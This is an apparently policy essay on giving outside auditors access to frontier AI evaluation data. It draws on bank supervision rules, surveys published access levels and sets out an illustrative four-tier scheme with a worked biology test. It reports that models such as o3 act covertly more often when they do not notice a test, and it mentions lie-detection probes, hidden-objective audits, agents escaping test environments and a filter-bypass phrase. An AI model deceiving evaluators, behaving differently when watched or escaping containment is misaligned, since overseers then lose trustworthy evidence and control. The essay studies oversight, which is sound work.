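American bank supervisors see far more than a vetted researcher would, but the public sees almost none of it. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can inspect a bank's internal records and question its staff. A bank cannot negotiate the scope of these inspections the way AI companies did with METR, because it needs the OCC's charter to operate, while American AI developers need no such licence.

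The examiners' reports and letters are called confidential supervisory information. Under the current rule, a bank may disclose them only with the agency's prior approval, with some exceptions (OCC, 2026). The OCC defends confidentiality as a way to keep exchanges between banks and their supervisor candid (*Bulletin 2026-37*, 2026).

A bank cannot publish even a favorable examination report without permission, so it cannot advertise the good findings and hide the bad ones. This rule is the reverse of the redaction right in METR's contracts.

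In August 2026 the OCC proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information with six kinds of recipient without asking for permission each time. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) sets out the conditions. For example, a bank could show the information to no more than two potential merger partners per deal, and to outside contractors only if they accept the OCC's power to examine and penalise them. Academic researchers are not among the six. A non-profit could combine anonymised information from several banks, but each collection could last no more than three months.

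Under the proposal, a business plan would be confidential in the OCC's files but not in the bank's own, provided the bank had not written it for the regulator. Giving the OCC a copy would not stop the bank from showing the plan to someone else. A similar rule would be useful in AI because a developer could not refuse researchers a transcript on the ground that a regulator already had it in confidence. Simpson Thacher doubts that the distinction is clear for internal documents that discuss regulatory problems, and AI developers have many such documents.

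Under this model, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisor is doing its job. The public learned only after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 that Federal Reserve examiners had found serious weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them in time. A similar AI regulator could see everything METR saw and more, but other scientists might still be unable to check its conclusions.

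Banks also have a reason for secrecy that AI developers lack. If depositors hear that a bank is in trouble, they withdraw their money and make the trouble worse. News of a flaw in an AI model can help attackers, mainly before the developer fixes it, and that is a reason to delay publication by weeks or months. The OCC's proposal would allow the release of supervisory information on request after 25 years, when today's AI models will be mainly of historical interest.

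## A worked tiered scheme for AI evaluation data

Bank examiners publish very little of what they see, and researchers in the EU have so far received little of the considerable platform data the law entitles them to. A scheme for AI evaluation data could avoid both outcomes by giving users different levels of access, depending on what they want to find out. Recent experiments give some idea of when deeper access matters.

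### How much access an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much access each probe had to the audited model's internals, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. A probe's size represented the auditor's computing power.

In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because more queries give a more accurate estimate of an average.

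In the second task, the probe received a query and an answer, and had to decide whether the model had really given that answer or a dishonest developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different query. With only the final answer, the probe scored 0.5 however many queries it had, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the model's raw numerical score added 0.08, its last internal layer 0.06 and its first internal layer another 0.05. A developer can easily swap one plausible answer for another, but the first layer is closest to the query and probably keeps traces of it.

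In the third task, probes had to detect lies told by four large language models. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, they averaged 0.92, and with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts, 0.98. Access to deeper layers barely improved the scores. But on kinds of lies missing from their training data, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67.

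The models in the first two tasks were tiny, so these figures don't transfer directly to a frontier model, but the pattern is more useful. Rechecking a score mostly requires plenty of transcripts, while investigating whether a developer doctored its answers probably requires seeing inside the model. Full access did not produce a reliable lie detector.

Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data found the objective, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not. This result alone doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, but it is a good reason to let some auditors see training data as well as test records.

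Transcripts can also mislead because a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. When researchers removed those passages, the share of cases in which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access doesn't allow. Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model found unwritten signs of such awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed most of it. Apollo Research specialises in testing models for deception and so has an interest in deeper access, but these figures support its case.

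### Published access levels

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows closer scrutiny. It also notes that existing secure auditing systems fall short of what is possible. Two papers from January 2026 try to define more precisely what access should mean.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can query a model before release, read its reasoning text and switch off its safety filters, and the developer gives them a summary of its own test results. At the second, they can also train the model further and see the probabilities it assigns to words, and the developer describes its test methods in detail. The third adds access to the model's internal workings,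 a breakdown of its training data and full transcripts of the developer's tests. Evaluators get at least 20 working days at every level, which is the EU code's norm for most tests, whereas two groups that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

These levels reserve the developer's test transcripts for the same evaluators who may inspect the model's internals. That seems too strict, because many transcripts are harmless. OpenAI later gave METR about 1,300 transcripts without letting it query the main model, so a developer can share transcripts without giving access to the model itself.

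Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels describe how far readers can trust an audit, given how long it lasted and what the auditors saw.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between the company's documents and what it does | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
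| 3 | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. As conditions of access, they say auditors should work in a secure environment where the company can't watch their tests, and should be liable for leaks. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the refusal against it. They also recommend that arbitrators settle disputes over access and redactions.

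### Four tiers

The scheme below borrows from these proposals and the pathogen databases. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody runs anything like it.

An independent non-profit acts as steward and assigns each record to a tier under published rules. Developers can object to an assignment but can't overrule it. The scheme covers tests the steward runs and any test whose score a developer quotes in public, in which case the developer must deposit the records behind the score.

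| | Public | Registered researchers | Secured environment | On-site only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Scores, margins of error, model version, settings, scoring rules, sample questions and transcripts | More harmless questions and transcripts, without reasoning text | All questions, answers, transcripts and reasoning text | Unreleased models, internal signals, training data |
| Users | Anyone, without a login | Anyone who proves their identity | Accredited auditors, approved for one project | At least two of the same auditors |
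| Terms | Cite the source | No training on the data; share it only with other registered users; publish freely | Only checked results leave | As in the secured environment |
| Credit | Each record names the people who wrote the test | Test-makers can reserve one announced analysis for six months, unless it concerns a danger | Auditors sign their report and cite the test-makers | Auditors sign their report and cite the test-makers |
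| Time limit | None | One year, renewable | 60 days | 20 working days, or longer if auditors show a need |
| Logging | None | Downloads | Every file opened and program run | Every file opened and program run; the steward keeps the log |

Reasoning text stays out of the registered tier because competitors could train their own models on it. Registered users can share data with registered colleagues, so team members don't have to work separately or share a password, as the British consortium did with its GISAID account. The reserved analysis comes from the 2009 Toronto rules. In this scheme, it protects university groups that write tests, and developers cannot reserve an analysis.

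The secured environment is a trusted research environment with the controls that Gomez and colleagues recommend for technical records. Users have no access to an external network, clipboard, removable drives or screen capture. The steward can also limit how many records a person opens in a day. OpenAI similarly limited the rate at which Apollo Research could see the reasoning text of o3 and o4-mini.

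Keeping the on-site log away from the developer is harder, because the auditors are using the developer's computers. The company's security staff need to know if someone is copying files, but its model-building teams don't need to see which transcripts interest an auditor, so the steward would release the log only to investigate a suspected leak. Auditors would still have to trust that the company was not keeping a second log.

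### One biology test, from questions to report

Suppose a university group writes 400 questions to test whether a model can help with difficult virology laboratory work, and a developer agrees to have an unreleased model tested on them. The steward's staff ask the model each question five times, producing 2,000 transcripts. The developer promises not to keep the questions or train on them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and it never receives the answers. The model gets 248 of the 400 questions right on most of its attempts, a score of 62% with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

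Every record starts in the secured environment. The university group then picks 100 questions that it considers harmless, 20 for the public and 80 for registered researchers. Reviewers need to check only the 500 transcripts that belong to those questions, because the other 1,500 stay in the secured environment. Four biosecurity specialists share the work, and two of them read each transcript. At six minutes per reading, this takes 100 hours, or 25 per specialist, compared with 400 hours for checking all 2,000 transcripts.

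The reviewers clear the 100 transcripts meant for the public. Of the 400 meant for registered researchers, they clear 360, cut a passage from 30 and hold back 10. A note marks each cut and gives the general reason, such as "laboratory method".

| When | Who | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Anyone | A notice naming the developer, the test and the planned publication date |
| Days 1–28 | The steward's staff | The questions and the transcripts as the model produces them |
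| From day 29 | Three auditors | All 400 questions with answers, and all 2,000 transcripts with reasoning text |
| Days 29–35 | Four reviewers | The 500 transcripts that might leave the secured environment |
| Days 29–56 | Two of the auditors, on site | The model's internal signals and the parts of its training data that concern virology |
| Days 63–70 | The developer | The draft report |
| Day 77 | Anyone | The score, methods, audit report, 20 questions and 100 transcripts |
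| Day 77 | Registered researchers | Another 80 questions and 390 transcripts |

If the developer launches the model before day 77, the score and settings become public on launch day. Buyers would then have the result, although the auditors might not have finished checking it.

The auditors' main job in the secured environment is to rescore a sample of transcripts and compare the results with the official score. They also look for signs that the model recognised the test, and check whether similar questions were already in its training data. Registered researchers can repeat the scoring on 490 transcripts, nearly a quarter of the total, but they depend on the auditors to find out whether the model did something alarming in the other 1,510.

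The 300 private questions also let the steward check later models for contamination. The model in this example scored 62% on both the released and private questions. If the developer's next model scores 80% on the released questions and 64% on the private ones, the steward reports only the 64%.

### Testing the scheme against four failures

*An arbitrary suspension.* Suppose a registered researcher publishes a chart that embarrasses the developer, which then complains that she shared transcripts with an unregistered colleague. After a similar dispute, GISAID suspended the scientists who had analysed the Wuhan market data. Under this scheme, the steward must send her a written notice naming the rule and the evidence. She has ten working days to answer and keeps her access in the meantime. If the steward suspects a continuing leak, it can freeze her account at once for up to five working days,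 or longer if an outside appeals panel agrees. A five-day freeze could still ruin urgent work, so her registered colleagues on the project keep their access.

Companies in METR's pilot could leave without the public knowing. In this scheme, the notice on day 1 rules this out. If the developer withdraws on day 40, the steward announces the withdrawal within two days and says what stage the work had reached. The steward keeps the 2,000 transcripts, and the auditors can still report on them, though they lose their on-site access. A developer with something to hide could still decline to start, and only a legal duty or a large customer can prevent that. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). But the audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements,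 which may not include a test like this one.

*Redaction of key evidence.* On day 63 the developer reads the draft and asks for three cuts: the finding that internal signals suggested the model recognised the test in 220 of the 2,000 transcripts, the description of a phrase that gets past the model's filters, and the description of a training method that reduced the model's errors.

The developer can redact on only four grounds: hazardous content, security, personal privacy, and trade secrets that would help a competitor copy a method. The phrase is removed as hazardous content and the training method as a trade secret. The finding about the 220 transcripts stays because, although embarrassing, it fits none of the four grounds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends a narrow right to redact, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and saying whether any cut matters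 to the conclusions. This scheme adds a second auditor from another organisation, who reads the uncut report and says publicly whether the published evidence supports the same conclusion.

Most of the arguments would be about trade secrets. A developer could claim that the figure of 220 reveals how it trains its models, and a panel without much technical knowledge might believe it. The panel could ask the second auditor, who would have read the evidence but had no part in writing the report.

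*A breach at the steward.* A steward that holds several developers' records is an attractive target, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that attackers already target evaluators. The unreleased models and training data stay with the developers, so an attacker could not steal them from the steward. The steward keeps each test in a separate store with its own keys, and puts a hidden mark in each user's copy of a file to help trace leaks. It must tell the affected contributors about a breach within 24 hours.

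These measures would limit the damage but not undo it. If someone stole the whole biology test, the university group would have to retire its 300 private questions, and the steward's insurance would pay for new ones. But the steward could not recall a hazardous transcript once it leaked, so it should destroy the most dangerous ones after the auditors have finished and any appeal is over, even though nobody could then recheck them.

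### Emergency release

The ordinary timetable is too slow for an incident like OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. METR first visited OpenAI 16 days after the end of the period it examined. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends targeted investigations after serious incidents and argues that agreeing on access in advance would speed up the response.

An emergency starts when a developer's AI system is confirmed to have escaped its test environment or broken into somebody else's computers, or when two auditors state in writing that a record shows an immediate danger. The developer must then stop deleting relevant logs and open them to three auditors within 24 hours. Within 72 hours, anyone whose systems are at risk gets the technical details needed to protect them. The steward publishes an account of the incident within 14 days. The extra access ends after 30 days unless the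 appeals panel extends it.

Suppose an auditor finds on day 33 of the biology test that the phrase used to get past the model's filters also works on two products already on sale, and a colleague confirms it. By day 36, the steward sends the phrase to the companies that make those products. Registered researchers and the public hear about the flaw on day 47, but they don't get the phrase.

The emergency rule gives hazardous records to more of the people who need them, but never to the public. It omits the outbreak exception in the pathogen proposals, because a transcript about how to make something dangerous is no safer during an incident.

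A false alarm would do little damage in the first day, since the auditors are already bound to confidentiality. The public account could do more damage, so the developer can bring a challenge to the panel. If the panel doesn't rule within the 14 days, the steward publishes the account.

### Who pays and who hears appeals

Frontier developers pay an independent body a levy proportional to their revenue. The steward assigns the auditors, so a developer can't choose them or stop paying because it dislikes their findings. Brundage and colleagues list a levy among several options, including payment by insurers or from funds a regulator administers, but recommend more research before choosing one.

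The scheme would be affordable. Suppose six developers each submit four models a year and each audit costs $1 million, the lower end of the estimate for the second assurance level. The audits would cost $24 million a year, and the steward's staff, computers and insurance would add $10 million. The total of $34 million is about a sixth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone plans to spend on building evaluation capacity with Accenture. The levy would also pay the university groups whose tests the steward uses, which have the least money of those involved. These payments are the only part of the scheme that resembles benefit-sharing.

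Appeals go to a panel of a lawyer, a security specialist and an AI researcher. None may have worked for a frontier developer, the steward or an audit firm in the previous two years. They rule within ten working days and publish their reasons, with hazardous details removed. Several governments appoint a pool of candidates, and the steward draws each panel from it by lot. This makes it harder for one government or company to control the panels. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for a body that would oversee auditors, where several governments could appoint and remove board members.

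### Objections

The auditors might come to see things the developers' way. A levy removes one reason for this but leaves others, such as the hope of a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised organisations on testing frontier AI for safety. They suggest that recent company employees could do narrow technical jobs without leading an audit, because a long ban on moving between developers and auditors could leave too few auditors.

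The registered tier provides another check. If the auditors accept generous scoring, an unconnected researcher can find and report the same mistakes in the 490 available transcripts. This works only for the less hazardous material, so an auditor who wanted to help a developer would do it in the other 1,510 transcripts or on site. The steward could pay a second team to rescore a random sample of those transcripts, but that team would come from the same small pool. Capture would be less likely and easier to notice than under private contracts, but it could still happen.

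False assurance is a more serious problem than capture. A company could pass the biology test and advertise the model as safe, although the test covered only one danger in one version of one model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. They also warn that a sound finding can become outdated when a model gets a new tool or a looser filter. The lie-detection probes did poorly on new kinds of lie, which is another reason for caution.

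The steward can reduce the problem by refusing to declare that a model has passed. It would instead report which version the auditors examined, what they did not check and which assurance level they reached. Each report would lapse when the developer significantly changed the model or its safeguards. Some buyers will still read only the headline, but they already rely on scores that companies publish about themselves, and a limited audit with stated gaps is better evidence.

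Developers might also respond by testing less. If quoting a score means depositing the records, a company could stop quoting scores, or run its most worrying tests informally and write nothing down. The scheme can't fully prevent this, but the steward would continue its own tests whatever the company did, and customers could ask why a developer had stopped publishing results that its competitors still published. A law requiring certain tests would work better than either of these safeguards.

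Finally, a developer's lawyers would point out that people suing the company could demand the steward's copies. Legislators could protect those copies while leaving the company's originals open to the courts, much as the proposed American banking rule does for business plans. Sharing would then leave the developer no worse off in court, and plaintiffs could still obtain everything they could have before.
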